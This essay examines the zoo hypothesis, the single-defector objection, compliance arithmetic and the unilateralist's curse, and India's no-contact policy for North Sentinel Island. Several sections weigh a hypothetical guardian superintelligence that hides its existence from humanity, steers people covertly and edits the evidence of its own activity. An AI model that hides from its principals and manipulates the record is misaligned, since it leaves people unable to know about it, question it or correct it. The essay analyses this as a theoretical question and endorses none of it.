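# Does non-interference need everyone to comply, and would a single guardian superintelligence solve the problem?

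## The zoo hypothesis and the idea of a single hidden guardian

The zoo hypothesis is the idea that extraterrestrial civilizations know about humanity and deliberately avoid contact. Astronomers discuss it as one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old and large galaxy shows no sign of anyone else. Critics usually object that many independent civilizations would all have to follow the same rule. In a variation that responds to this objection, only a single superintelligence has to follow it, protecting humanity while concealing its own existence. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has good evidence for either arrangement. They are of theoretical interest, for studying what it would take for the powerful to leave a weaker society alone, or at least let it believe that no one else exists.

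### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that critics have disputed both the attribution to Fermi and whether a question amounts to a paradox, and he credits David Viewing with first making the underlying argument explicit in 1975. Roughly, it starts from the premises that planets are common around stars, that the physics and chemistry that permitted life on Earth hold throughout the observable universe, and that life appeared early in Earth's history. The Galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, while Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If life is common, and if technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, other technological species should be some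 2.5 billion years ahead of humanity on average, which is ample time to travel. The radio astronomer John Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, thought that humanity's unmanned probes could take over the Galaxy in a few hundred thousand years, and probes a thousand times slower would still finish within a few hundred million. Yet nobody has taken over Earth, where evolution has run for billions of years without obvious interference.

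Any of these premises may be false, and most proposed solutions deny one of them. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, mentions the possibilities that few or no other civilizations exist, and that civilizations find colonizing the Galaxy too expensive or too damaging. Under the zoo hypothesis, other civilizations are numerous and capable but choose to stay silent.

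### Ball's zoo and Fogg's interdict

Ball had put forward this answer in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), published in the planetary science journal *Icarus*. He suggested that extraterrestrial intelligence may be almost everywhere, and that its failure to interact with humanity makes sense if it has set Earth aside as "part of a wilderness area or zoo". He was arguing against the idea, popular among searchers, that other civilizations are trying to get in touch. He also thought that only the most technologically advanced civilizations matter to the question, because they will be "in some sense, in control of the universe" (quoted in Felton 2023, *The Zoo Hypothesis*). This remark does not settle how many such civilizations there are.

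A later paper, *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015), defines the hypothesis as the claim that one or more civilizations know humanity exists, can reach it, and have decided neither to disturb it nor to make themselves known. All of these conditions are necessary. Civilizations that had never noticed Earth would have no policy towards it, and those that could not reach it would not be showing restraint by staying away. In his 1985 paper, Ball listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question and distinguished civilizations that ignore humanity, because it poses no threat and has nothing they want, from those that study it inconspicuously. Only the second group fits the zoo hypothesis.

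Forgan collects several possible motives for keeping such a zoo from the literature. Extraterrestrials may consider humans too primitive, think it dangerous to interfere with civilizations at this stage, or value Earth as a specimen for their anthropologists and historians. Ball came to favour a reason that T. B. H. Kuiper and M. Morris had given in *Science* in 1977, that full contact with a superior civilization would cut short humanity's own development. If the visitors already knew almost everything, humans could only learn from them, and Ball disliked the prospect of being "a perpetual pupil". The physicist and novelist David Brin discussed the zoo in 1983 as one kind of quarantine. As Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) recounts, the observers might be waiting for humanity to mature enough to join a galactic network, or might leave young planets undisturbed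 while their species develop.

Observers would act differently depending on which of these motives they had. If they are waiting for humanity to mature, they will one day end the isolation themselves. Observers who want an undisturbed specimen have no reason to end it, and no obvious reason to prevent a catastrophe, which might be what they learn most from. But if they stay away for humanity's own good, it is hard to see why they would let it perish to preserve its independence. Pure abstention therefore fits curiosity better than benevolence, although the literature often attributes both motives to the same observers.

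The closest relative of the zoo hypothesis is the interdict hypothesis, which Martyn Fogg proposed in 1987. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, summarizes it as a ban on contacting humanity or revealing oneself to it, for the sake of both sides. The two hypotheses differ mostly in emphasis, and *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) treats them together as a uniform policy of avoiding all contact, including visible traces, for reasons of ethics, prudence or practicality. But the word "interdict" makes it clearer than "zoo" does that the policy is a prohibition, which has to reach even those who would rather not obey it.

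People dispute how seriously to take these ideas, partly because the evidence can never be very good. Ball conceded this in 1973, in a passage that Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII* reproduces. He predicted that humans will never find the others, since they do not want to be found and have the technology to prevent it. A discovery would refute the hypothesis, but continued silence cannot confirm it, because an empty galaxy would be silent too. Crawford thinks this is slightly too pessimistic. A spacefaring society sheds debris, including micron-sized specks that starlight pushes into interstellar space, and even a careful quarantine might fail to keep them out of the Solar System. Finding such specks in lunar soil would be evidence that technological species had existed, but not that any of them had adopted a policy about Earth.

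Crawford nevertheless regards the zoo hypothesis as the most plausible way to reconcile a galaxy full of technological species with the lack of evidence for them. But he leans toward the alternative that such species have always been very rare, because he sees no reason to expect that many of them would all follow the same rules. A single defector could apparently end the isolation for everyone, whether it broke the rule from malice, kindness, curiosity or error. The hypothesis therefore seems to need compliance from every agent able to break the rule.

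### A world order with one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He takes the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency at the top could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

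A singleton is defined by the structure of power, whoever holds it. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else was strong enough to threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A singleton can contain many different independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants may even decide how it acts. Bostrom counts an agency as a singleton only if it has no independent equals within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if it had independent space colonies or alien civilizations as neighbours.

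According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but no one can rely on the others to show it. His examples include arms races and a race to colonize space that burns up the resources everyone hoped to use. Getting many civilizations to leave one young planet alone looks like the same type of problem, which is why the concept of a singleton is relevant to the zoo hypothesis.

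The guardian idea comes from a remark in Bostrom's note that a singleton that is a superintelligent machine might be "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants". It might only maintain a few background conditions, such as those on which security depends, or carry out some other minimal tasks of government. People would live much as before, but the singleton would prevent certain things from happening.

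Bostrom makes this remark in passing, while warning readers not to assume that a singleton must have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to micro-manage. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he does not predict a hidden one. An agency can also go unnoticed in daily life without being secret. Few people think about the engineers who keep the electricity grid's frequency steady, though anyone can find out that they exist. The guardian is a hypothetical superintelligence that protects humanity while concealing its existence. It goes further than Bostrom's machine because the people it protects do not know there is anything to look for, and it has to keep them unaware as well as safe.

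### What a non-interference rule may forbid

The zookeepers and the guardian are both supposed to follow a non-interference rule, which forbids them to contact a less advanced society, steer it or reveal themselves to it. Such a rule can include one, two or all three of these prohibitions, and much of the argument about compliance depends on which ones it includes.

It may forbid revealing oneself. This covers messages and visible spacecraft, and also the traces that an agent never meant to leave.

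A non-interference rule may forbid steering events, meaning changing what happens in the protected society. Ball's 1985 list treats steering separately from visibility. Civilizations that watch without being noticed are his zookeepers, while those that are "occasionally even dabbling in our affairs" belong to another category. A civilization can steer events without revealing itself. If it nudged an asteroid off a collision course with Earth before any telescope had recorded it, history would change and no one on Earth would have reason to suspect it. Revealing itself without steering events is much harder, because merely knowing that a superior civilization exists would change the society that found out. Anyone who objects to steering therefore has to object to nearly all revealing as well, but an agent can care a great deal about secrecy and very little about leaving events alone.

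Finally, the rule may forbid letting others do either of these things. An agent can obey the bans on revealing and steering by staying at home, but this ban requires it to watch other agents and, if necessary, stop them. Without it, each civilization is responsible only for its own conduct, and the isolation lasts only as long as they all comply. *Aliens on Earth* (2012) states that declaring Earth a forbidden zone assumes the aliens have efficient control over their own trespassers and over accidental disclosures. Accidents matter because even a civilization that intends to follow the rules may be careless.

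The keepers of a zoo can in principle obey all of these prohibitions at once, because the trespassers are other extraterrestrials, whom they can turn back beyond the Solar System without affecting the people inside. A guardian cannot, because many of the dangers it protects humanity from, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease, come from humanity itself. It cannot prevent them without changing what people do or what results from their actions. Protecting humanity therefore sometimes requires steering it, and a machine that never did so would only be an observer.

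The guardian's rule is therefore narrower than the zoo's. It has to conceal itself and prevent others from exposing it, but it may steer its wards where protection requires this, and presumably nowhere else. This exception is significant, because someone has to decide which harms are grave enough to justify intervention, and people who do not know that the guardian exists can neither ask for its help nor complain about it. Ball, writing about aliens who dabble in human affairs, argued that hidden meddling would make the results of human experiments and observations suspect and so undermine the foundations of science. He therefore placed the possibility outside science, while insisting that this did not make it wrong. The same problem arises with a guardian that tampers with the evidence of its own activity, since its wards would be reasoning from a record that it had edited.

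### Many around one planet, or one among many people

Forgan expects a policy of leaving Earth alone to be enforceable only if there is just one extraterrestrial civilization within contact range, or if a universal policy or treaty forbids everyone to interfere. The guardian resembles the first case, except that it is on Earth. It is supposed to have no equals, so it needs no treaty.

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough to blur this contrast somewhat. He allows that a singleton could arise if all sufficiently advanced cultures converged on fundamentally the same values, or if a single self-enforcing moral code spread. Astrobiologists use the term "uniformity of motive" for the assumption that all civilizations want to leave humanity alone. If that agreement were deep enough, and extended to acting together against outsiders, the civilizations might themselves amount to a singleton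 in Bostrom's sense. The two cases differ in whether restraint depends on many independent agents who must each keep choosing it, or on one agent with the power to hold the rest to its choice.

They also differ in where the powerful party is. In the zoo hypothesis, the civilizations surround a planet whose inhabitants cannot yet reach them or create another civilization as powerful. The guardian lives among the humans it guards, who may be able to build a second superintelligence. It is also a large and complicated system that stays hidden only if its own parts do not reveal it. The question is whether replacing many civilizations with one hidden superintelligence would remove the need for universal compliance, or whether rival AI builders and the guardian's own components would become the new potential defectors.

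## Why one defector can be enough, and when it is not

The objection that a single defector would undo the zoo is almost as old as the zoo hypothesis. Two years after Ball's paper, Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Some explanations of Fact A are physical (interstellar travel is too hard) and some concern timing (nobody has had long enough to get here). Hart called the zoo hypothesis a sociological explanation, one in which extraterrestrials could have come but chose not to. He thought the single-defector objection defeated all the sociological explanations.

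Hart's example was the idea that advanced civilizations prefer spiritual contemplation to travel. This might explain why the inhabitants of an imaginary planet, Vega III, stayed at home in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, and a thousand years later the Vegans might be less spiritual and more curious. Even if they never changed, their temperament would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. An explanation based on motive therefore has to hold for "every race in the Galaxy, and at every time". Hart added that a mechanism effective 90% of the time would still not be enough, since the exceptions could settle Earth.

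Brin (1983), in *The 'Great Silence'*, generalized the same thought into a principle he called non-exclusiveness: diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Anyone who claims that all civilizations behave alike therefore has to name the mechanism.

The objection got its current name, the "monocultural fallacy", from Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. The fallacy is to take an explanation that could be true of one culture of one species and apply it to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history. One of their examples is the idea that aliens bar immature species from an interstellar club. They also argue that it doesn't help to suppose that only a few spacefaring species have ever arisen, so that the explanation has fewer cases to cover, because this amounts to saying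 that intelligent life is rare, which was Hart's conclusion.

"Fallacy" is perhaps too strong a word, because a claim about every civilization can be sound. For example, no civilization travels faster than light, because physics constrains them all. A similar claim about motives would need something that constrains motives in the same way. Crawford is sympathetic to the zoo hypothesis but sees nothing that would do this, and he points out that some civilizations may want humans to detect them.

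### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose that n agents are able to break the non-interference rule, and that each of them does so with probability p during the period in question, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one defection is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Agents able to break the rule (n) | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
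| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

With p at 1%, a defection becomes more likely than not once there are 69 agents. The last row uses Hart's figure of 10,000 civilizations, which he chose to show how implausible it is that all of them had destroyed themselves. For the chance of any defection to stay at 10%, each agent's chance must be about 0.1 divided by n, which is roughly one in a thousand for 100 agents and one in 100,000 for 10,000 agents. Because larger populations require each agent to be more reliable, the zoo hypothesis is harder to defend the more extraterrestrials it includes.

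The number n should include every agent that can break the rule on its own, so a civilization whose private citizens own starships may count many times over. It should also include civilizations that no longer exist, if they could have acted while the rule had to hold. Crawford applies an optimistic version of the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating the number of civilizations, to the whole history of the Galaxy. If one technological species arises each year and lasts a thousand years, only about a thousand exist at any time, but about ten billion have existed altogether. Most of them might never have left home, and those would not count. But if they all could have reached Earth, a one-in-ten-billion chance of defection each would give the 63% chance of at least one defection shown in the table.

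### How long the rule must have held

A probability of defection is of little use unless it covers a stated period. If n civilizations each defect independently at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one defection in T years is 1 − e^(−nrT). This chance depends only on the product nrT, so having ten times as many civilizations raises it as much as waiting ten times as long.

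If a hundred civilizations each defect once in a million years on average, the chance of at least one defection over a thousand years is 9.5%. Over two billion years, the expected number of defections is 200,000. For an even chance of no defections in those two billion years, each civilization would have to average no more than one defection in about 290 billion years, or some twenty times the age of the universe.

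*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* notes that Earth's atmosphere has carried a detectable signature of life for more than two billion years, so anyone looking for living planets had plenty of time to find this one. Centauri Dreams quotes Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who reason that the zoo's rules may have had to stay in force ever since the first colonizing civilization appeared, which might also mean billions of years.

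However, the rule may have had to prevent settlement and contact over different periods. Fact A is only about settlement, and Hart explicitly allowed that extraterrestrials may have visited Earth in the past, provided none stayed. Contact was possible only once Earth had inhabitants who could understand a message. The astrophysicist Amri Wandel has suggested, in work that Centauri Dreams also describes, that if extraterrestrials care mainly about technological societies, they need to have enforced their policy for only a few thousand years, or perhaps a few hundred.

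Wandel's suggestion makes the rule about contact far easier to keep, but it does not explain why nobody settled Earth in the billions of years before there were humans to protect. Hart calculated that a species travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with pauses between voyages, would cross most of the Galaxy in well under two million years. In 1981, William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated that civilizations with no population growth would take about ten billion years, which would mean that settlers had not arrived yet. Wright and colleagues dispute this and put the maximum at less than a billion years. Defenders of the zoo hypothesis can therefore propose a short-lived rule, but they need a separate explanation for why nobody settled Earth earlier.

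The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. Hart's Vegans seem to reconsider space travel every thousand years, as if each generation decided afresh. A civilization with stable institutions might be most likely to break the rule when it is young and almost never do so later, which would make two billion years of compliance less surprising than the formula implies. Brin noticed, however, that stars circle the Galaxy at different speeds, so Earth's neighbours change, and over a long enough period many different civilizations would be the closest one. An agreement among only the present neighbours would therefore not have been enough.

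### Well-meaning defectors

Defectors can be well-meaning as well as rebellious or criminal, so p may not be tiny even among wise and kind civilizations. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even agents who care only about the common good will act against the judgment of the rest, and will do so too often.

In their model, each of N agents can carry out an initiative that affects everyone. Its true value, V*, is the same whoever carries it out, but no agent knows it. Each agent sees V* plus a random error and goes ahead if the total is positive. If V* is negative, the chance that a particular agent goes ahead by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same as the compliance formula, except that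 p is now the chance of an honest misjudgment.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of acting wrongly, and the chance that at least one of four agents does so is about 50%. Contact with humanity might be a much clearer mistake. But even if its true value were three standard deviations below zero, giving each civilization only about a 0.13% chance of thinking it a good idea, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 13% with a hundred civilizations and 49% with five hundred. This happens even though no individual judgment is biased, because the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate tends to lie further above the truth in larger groups.

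One of the paper's examples is close to a small-scale version of the zoo. A sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player gives away the secret, thinking it would be more fun for the coach to know. In another, a well-meant act does great damage. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, but in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting "a touch of home" and some hunting. The descendants of his dozen or two rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Extraterrestrials who all wanted the best for humanity could similarly disagree about whether to warn humans who had just built nuclear weapons, and the one with the most faith in human good sense would speak.

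Defenders of the zoo hypothesis can still reply that p need not stay fixed as n grows, because agents who understand their situation can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions about how values and errors vary, an agent should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents and 1 when there are four. Agents who know roughly how many others there are can apply such a threshold without communicating, so civilizations thousands of light-years apart could use one too. An agent could also consider whether a majority of those able to act would approve, and hold back if it thought they would not.

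But these remedies work fully only if everyone adopts them. A civilization that had never thought about the curse, or that rejected the correction, would go on acting on its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now see as progress came from dissidents who ignored their contemporaries' views, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a case where deferring to one's peers might have been wrong. An extraterrestrial dissident could make the same argument for contacting Earth, and might be right, but the contact would end the zoo's isolation whether or not it was justified.

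### From defection to breach

The formula gives the chance that someone breaks the rule, but the zoo hypothesis requires only that humans have not found out. For a defection to become a breach, the defector has to reach Earth or get a signal there, escape interception, attract notice, persuade people that it is what it appears to be, and leave a lasting effect. If a defector's chance of doing all of this is q, the chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − pq)^n.

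If somebody intercepts 99% of defectors, and every other stage of a defection succeeds automatically, q is 1% and pq is 0.01%. The chance of a breach then falls from 63% to 1% with a hundred civilizations, and is only 4.9% even with five hundred. Interception achieves this without making the dissenters fewer or less determined. The rule therefore has to be universally effective, but universal agreement is only one way to make it so.

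This does not make the requirement easy to meet. The calculation assumes that each defector tries only once. A defector who tried a hundred times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so repeated attempts can cancel the benefit of interception. Long periods have the same effect. In the earlier example of a hundred civilizations that each defect once in a million years, stopping 99% of attempts reduces the chance of a breach over a thousand years from 9.5% to about 0.1%. Over two billion years, about 2,000 defections would still succeed. Interception can plausibly enforce a rule against contacting humans, but it would have to be close to perfect to keep settlers off an empty Earth for two billion years.

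Distance also limits which civilizations could have contacted humans by now. A civilization that wanted to speak to humans in particular would first have to learn that they exist. If it detected the effects of farming, which began about ten thousand years ago, it could be at most about 5,000 light-years away, because light from Earth has to reach it and its reply has to travel back. The galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so this excludes most possible defectors for now. But it doesn't exclude any that already have probes near Earth, and the zookeepers presumably have some.

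But a radio message is harder to stop than a ship. Nobody can warn the keepers that it is coming, because the warning would travel no faster than the message, and they would have to block or jam it close to its destination.

Even after something has arrived, humans may fail to recognize it. Crawford quotes a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco* in which astrophysicists have so many theories that they can explain every kind of emission without supposing that anyone sent it. Crawford takes this possibility seriously but doubts that it accounts for the whole silence, since humans would recognize many alien activities as artificial at once. Humans may also disbelieve the evidence. Hart thought he didn't even need to give his reasons for rejecting the idea that UFOs are extraterrestrial, since so few astronomers accepted it. If a real visitor left behind only a few witnesses and a blurred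 photograph, scientists would probably disbelieve the report, as they already do many others.

An effect can also last without anyone noticing its cause. In *Xenology*, Brin says that visitors to the early Earth could have changed the planet's entire history just by being careless with their rubbish or their latrine. They would have broken any rule against steering events, but nobody existed to notice them. People may also notice a visit and then lose the evidence. If a ship had landed in front of a Bronze Age village, the villagers would have believed in it, but their descendants would have inherited only a legend.

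A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams essay concluded from human enclaves and isolated tribes that a zoo does not have to be completely sealed to have some relevance. That seems right for accidental and half-hearted defections, most of which would fail at one stage or another, but it is less reassuring if a defector wants to end the isolation. That defector would send a message humans could not mistake for a natural signal, repeat it until several observatories had recorded it, and perhaps include something that nobody on Earth knew but anyone could check. Stopping such a defector would depend almost entirely on interception, since the later stages offer little protection.

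### Whether the civilizations are independent

Everything so far has assumed that the civilizations decide independently, and most defences of the zoo hypothesis amount to denying this. The denial can make a large difference. Take a hundred civilizations with an average chance of defection of 1%, which gives a 63% chance of at least one defection if they are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that some common cause restrains all of them, and a 10% chance that no such cause exists and each one defects with probability 10%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one defection is now just under 10%, and it remains there however many civilizations one adds. In general, if c is the probability that a common cause restrains everyone, the formula becomes

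(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n],

where p is each civilization's chance of defecting if the common cause is absent. The result can never exceed 1 − c. When Forgan writes that uniformity of motive grows less and less likely as more civilizations arise, he is right if they arise independently, but not if whatever restrains the first hundred also restrains the next thousand.

Civilizations' choices might also be correlated within groups. Forgan observes that where several civilizations share a culture, the group replaces the single civilization as the basic unit. A hundred civilizations in five blocs would then count as five agents, and if each bloc had a 1% chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would be 4.9%. If all the civilizations formed one bloc, n would be 1, as it would be with a guardian. But a bloc counts as one agent only if its members do what it decides, so n rises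 again if any of them can send a message on their own.

Any common cause also has to work without exceptions. If it restrains all the civilizations but leaves each with an independent 0.1% chance of an accident or a dissident, the chance of at least one defection is still 9.5% with a hundred civilizations and 39% with five hundred. Whether a common cause could prevent defection therefore depends on how likely such a cause is and how few exceptions it allows.

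**Convergent values.** Some writers expect advanced civilizations to end up alike. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) compares the universe to a living organism, in which evolutionary processes are experimental and diverge, while developmental processes are conservative and converge on predictable results. If moral progress were developmental in this sense, mature civilizations might all come to respect young ones. Brin lists several examples of convergence in biology, including the similar bodies of dolphins, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs, but he uses them to argue about whether intelligence evolves.

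Swimmers converge on similar shapes because water resists a badly shaped body in every ocean, but nobody has identified anything that would penalize a civilization for greeting a less advanced one, so the analogy gives the zoo hypothesis little support. Even if every civilization respected young societies, they might disagree about how to act on that respect. One might stay away, while another might step in to prevent a nuclear war. In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, agents with identical values still reach different decisions because of errors in their judgment. Convergence would therefore protect the zoo only if it extended to judgments about particular cases.

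Evolutionary selection could make civilizations behave alike without any agreement between them. Kent's *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) raises the possibility that life detectable over interstellar distances has evolved in many places, but that selection on a cosmic scale tends to extinguish those who advertise themselves. IFLScience's *A New Slightly More Comforting Explanation for the Absence of Aliens* reports two astrobiologists' milder suggestion that species may fail from expanding too fast, as cities and nations have, while those that recognize the danger flourish without spreading far.

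Selection is a better candidate for a common cause than moral progress, because a reckless civilization can disappear without being persuaded of anything. But it may select for the wrong trait. Fear of dangerous neighbours is a reason to avoid broadcasting across the Galaxy, but not a reason to avoid speaking quietly to humans, who threaten nobody, through a probe already in the Solar System. Selection also takes time, so there could always be young civilizations it had not yet eliminated. And a civilization that never spreads far enough to reach Earth is not following a non-interference rule. If this kind of restraint explains the silence, it does so by reducing n, and the zoo hypothesis becomes unnecessary. Wright and colleagues argue that many of these sustainability explanations themselves commit the monocultural fallacy, since they require every expanding species to fail.

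**Treaties and clubs.** Civilizations might also coordinate on purpose. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell introduced the idea of a "Galactic Club", whose members might agree to wait until a young society matures. Forgan considers a universal treaty, citing Robert Freitas's 1977 work on interstellar law. A treaty can make each member less likely to defect, and members can use it to organize the interception of those who defect anyway.

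Human experience gives this reply some support. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts Bostrom and colleagues' argument but thinks institutions often limit the curse. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, even if it could afford to, because states now settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations. These negotiations force the parties to share their information and estimates, and end when all the powerful actors at least grudgingly accept the result.

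But Armstrong adds that the remaining objectors are few, less powerful and overruled. Someone has to be able to overrule them, so such a treaty already includes enforcement. He also thinks that institutions work because they have adapted to past problems, and he expects the curse to be strongest where society has no protective measures, as with new technologies and rare catastrophes. A galactic club might have learned from its failures if it had looked after thousands of young planets, but not if it was facing its first. In either case, the treaty would not bind a civilization that arose after the signing and had not yet heard of it.

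Other proposals rely on a single dominant party. In a passage reprinted by Science Frontiers, Brin imagines a long-lived elder culture that instilled in later spacefarers a tradition of respect for the hidden potential of life. Bracewell's "pre-emptive civilization" would impose its rules on those that came after it. Steven Soter's 2005 essay on "cosmic quarantine" goes further. According to the blog post *Fermi Paradox review article* (2009), it imagines a benign super-civilization that blocks aggressive expansion. The blogger found this a pleasant thought but needlessly complicated. It doesn't depend on what the other civilizations want, though, as long as one of them can stop the rest.

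Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial motive, so any value for c is a guess, and silence does little to narrow the range. With five hundred independent civilizations and p at 1%, the chance of no defection would be only 0.7%, so if defections reliably led to breaches, silence would be strong evidence against such a Galaxy. But a perfectly coordinated Galaxy would be as silent as an empty one. Hart noted that theories of alien behaviour can draw on only one technological species, which "has explored and colonized every portion of the globe it could". He did not claim that others must do the same. Some human governments now also forbid outsiders to approach isolated peoples, and the results of those bans can be examined.

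## No-contact rules on Earth and what breaches have done to them

Some governments forbid everyone, including their own citizens, to approach peoples who have chosen to live in isolation. Each of these governments is far stronger than anyone else within its borders, so the rule does not depend on an agreement among equals. But a great many people are able to break it, and some have. India's protection of North Sentinel Island and Brazil's policy in the Amazon show the results of such breaches.

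### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Andaman archipelago in the Bay of Bengal. Its inhabitants, the Sentinelese, hunt and gather, speak a language no outsider understands, and usually drive visitors away with arrows. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair, the colonial capital. The couple soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children home with presents.

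The legal ban dates from a regulation that India's president issued in 1956. *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* (1956), published in The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette, allowed the islands' Chief Commissioner to declare reserved areas and to bar anyone outside the aboriginal tribes from entering without an official pass. Trespassers risked up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. The regulation came into force on 1 July 1956, and a notice of April 1957 lists North Sentinel among the areas it covers, with the coastline as the boundary. The entry ban restricts only outsiders, so it does not stop the Sentinelese from leaving. Because officials can issue passes, the government decides who may make contact and can make contact itself.

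Indian anthropologists began taking gifts to North Sentinel Island in 1967, mostly without getting close to anyone. According to Outlook Traveller, a team that included the anthropologist Madhumala Chattopadhyay handed coconuts directly to islanders standing in the water in early 1991. A larger team returned on 21 February, and unarmed Sentinelese climbed aboard its ship to collect more. Chattopadhyay later advised against further contact, saying that the tribes' troubles had begun only when outsiders arrived. The Indian government stopped the visits later in the 1990s.

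In February 2019 a minister described the policy to parliament as "eyes-on and hands-off", according to NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019). By then the reserve extended five kilometres out to sea, and coast guard ships, aircraft and police boats patrolled around it. The minister reported one confrontation with the Sentinelese in ten years. There may have been more landings, since a poacher who came and went without meeting anybody would not be counted.

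One landing did end in a confrontation, when the American missionary John Allen Chau went to the island in November 2018 to convert its people. Hauser and Kumar (2025), in *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe's island*, report that the fishermen who had taken him there saw his body being dragged on the beach. The authorities never recovered it, which IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* attributes to fears that another approach would endanger or provoke the islanders. The state kept to its own no-contact rule even after a foreigner had died.

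A defection goes through several stages before it becomes a breach, and Chau got through most of them. The patrols did not intercept him, he reached the island, and the islanders noticed him. His visit had no known lasting effect because the Sentinelese killed him. In 2006 they had also killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, apparently by accident. In both cases the protected people stopped the outsiders themselves after the state had failed to. Nobody outside the island can tell whether any of these men left an infection behind.

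### The visitor of 2025

The next known intruder was Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old YouTuber from Arizona. According to CTV News' *U.S. tourist arrested for landing on forbidden Indian tribal island*, hotel staff stopped him from setting out in an inflatable kayak in October 2024, and a second attempt failed in January 2025. On 29 March 2025 he crossed about 35 kilometres of open sea in a motorised inflatable boat. He blew a whistle offshore for about an hour, then landed for five minutes, left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, collected some sand and filmed himself. *US tourist arrested for entering forbidden Indian island* (Godbole, 2025) reports that he made no contact with the tribe.

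Polyakov kept trying until he got through, and no patrol met him on the way in or out. A local fisherman spotted him on his return, IBTimes UK reports, and the police arrested him two days after the landing. His camera supplied much of the evidence. The patrols may well deter others from setting out, but in this case hotel staff and a fisherman did more than the coast guard. A quieter visitor without a camera might have escaped the law.

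His reasons resemble those of the well-meaning defector. He told reporters that he wanted to give the islanders a gift representative of his civilization, and "to propel them thousands of years into the future". He had considered the risk of disease but dismissed it because he was vaccinated against flu and measles and did not intend to meet anyone, though the whistle makes that intention hard to believe. Polyakov was relying on his own estimate of a risk that other people would bear. Caroline Pearce, the director of Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, called his behaviour idiotic and pointed out that common diseases such as flu and measles could wipe out an uncontacted people.

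The law had become stricter since 1956. Lok Sabha's *Buffer Zone* (2012), a ministerial reply to the lower house of India's parliament, lists penalties that took effect in July 2012, including three years in prison for encroaching on a reserve or filming its people and seven for introducing alcohol or explosives. Hauser and Kumar say the charges against Polyakov carried a maximum of five years. Andaman Sheekha reported that the court released him on bail on 27 April 2025 but barred him from leaving the islands. A year later he left for home. The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence in North Sentinel Island breach* cites officials who said he had served a jail term and paid a fine of 15,000 rupees. IBTimes UK mentions only the fine, worth about £127, and adds that he had kept copies of the footage he surrendered. He published a video of the visit on 22 May 2026.

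Polyakov's punishment kept him away from the island for a while, but it came after he had already done what he went there to do. The death of his predecessor, Chau, had not deterred him either, and reportedly intensified his fixation on the island, according to IBTimes UK. The Sentinelese nevertheless remain isolated. Polyakov saw no one through his binoculars before he landed, and if an islander later found the can on the beach, it was one more object from outsiders the Sentinelese already knew existed.

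### The Jarawa, under the same law

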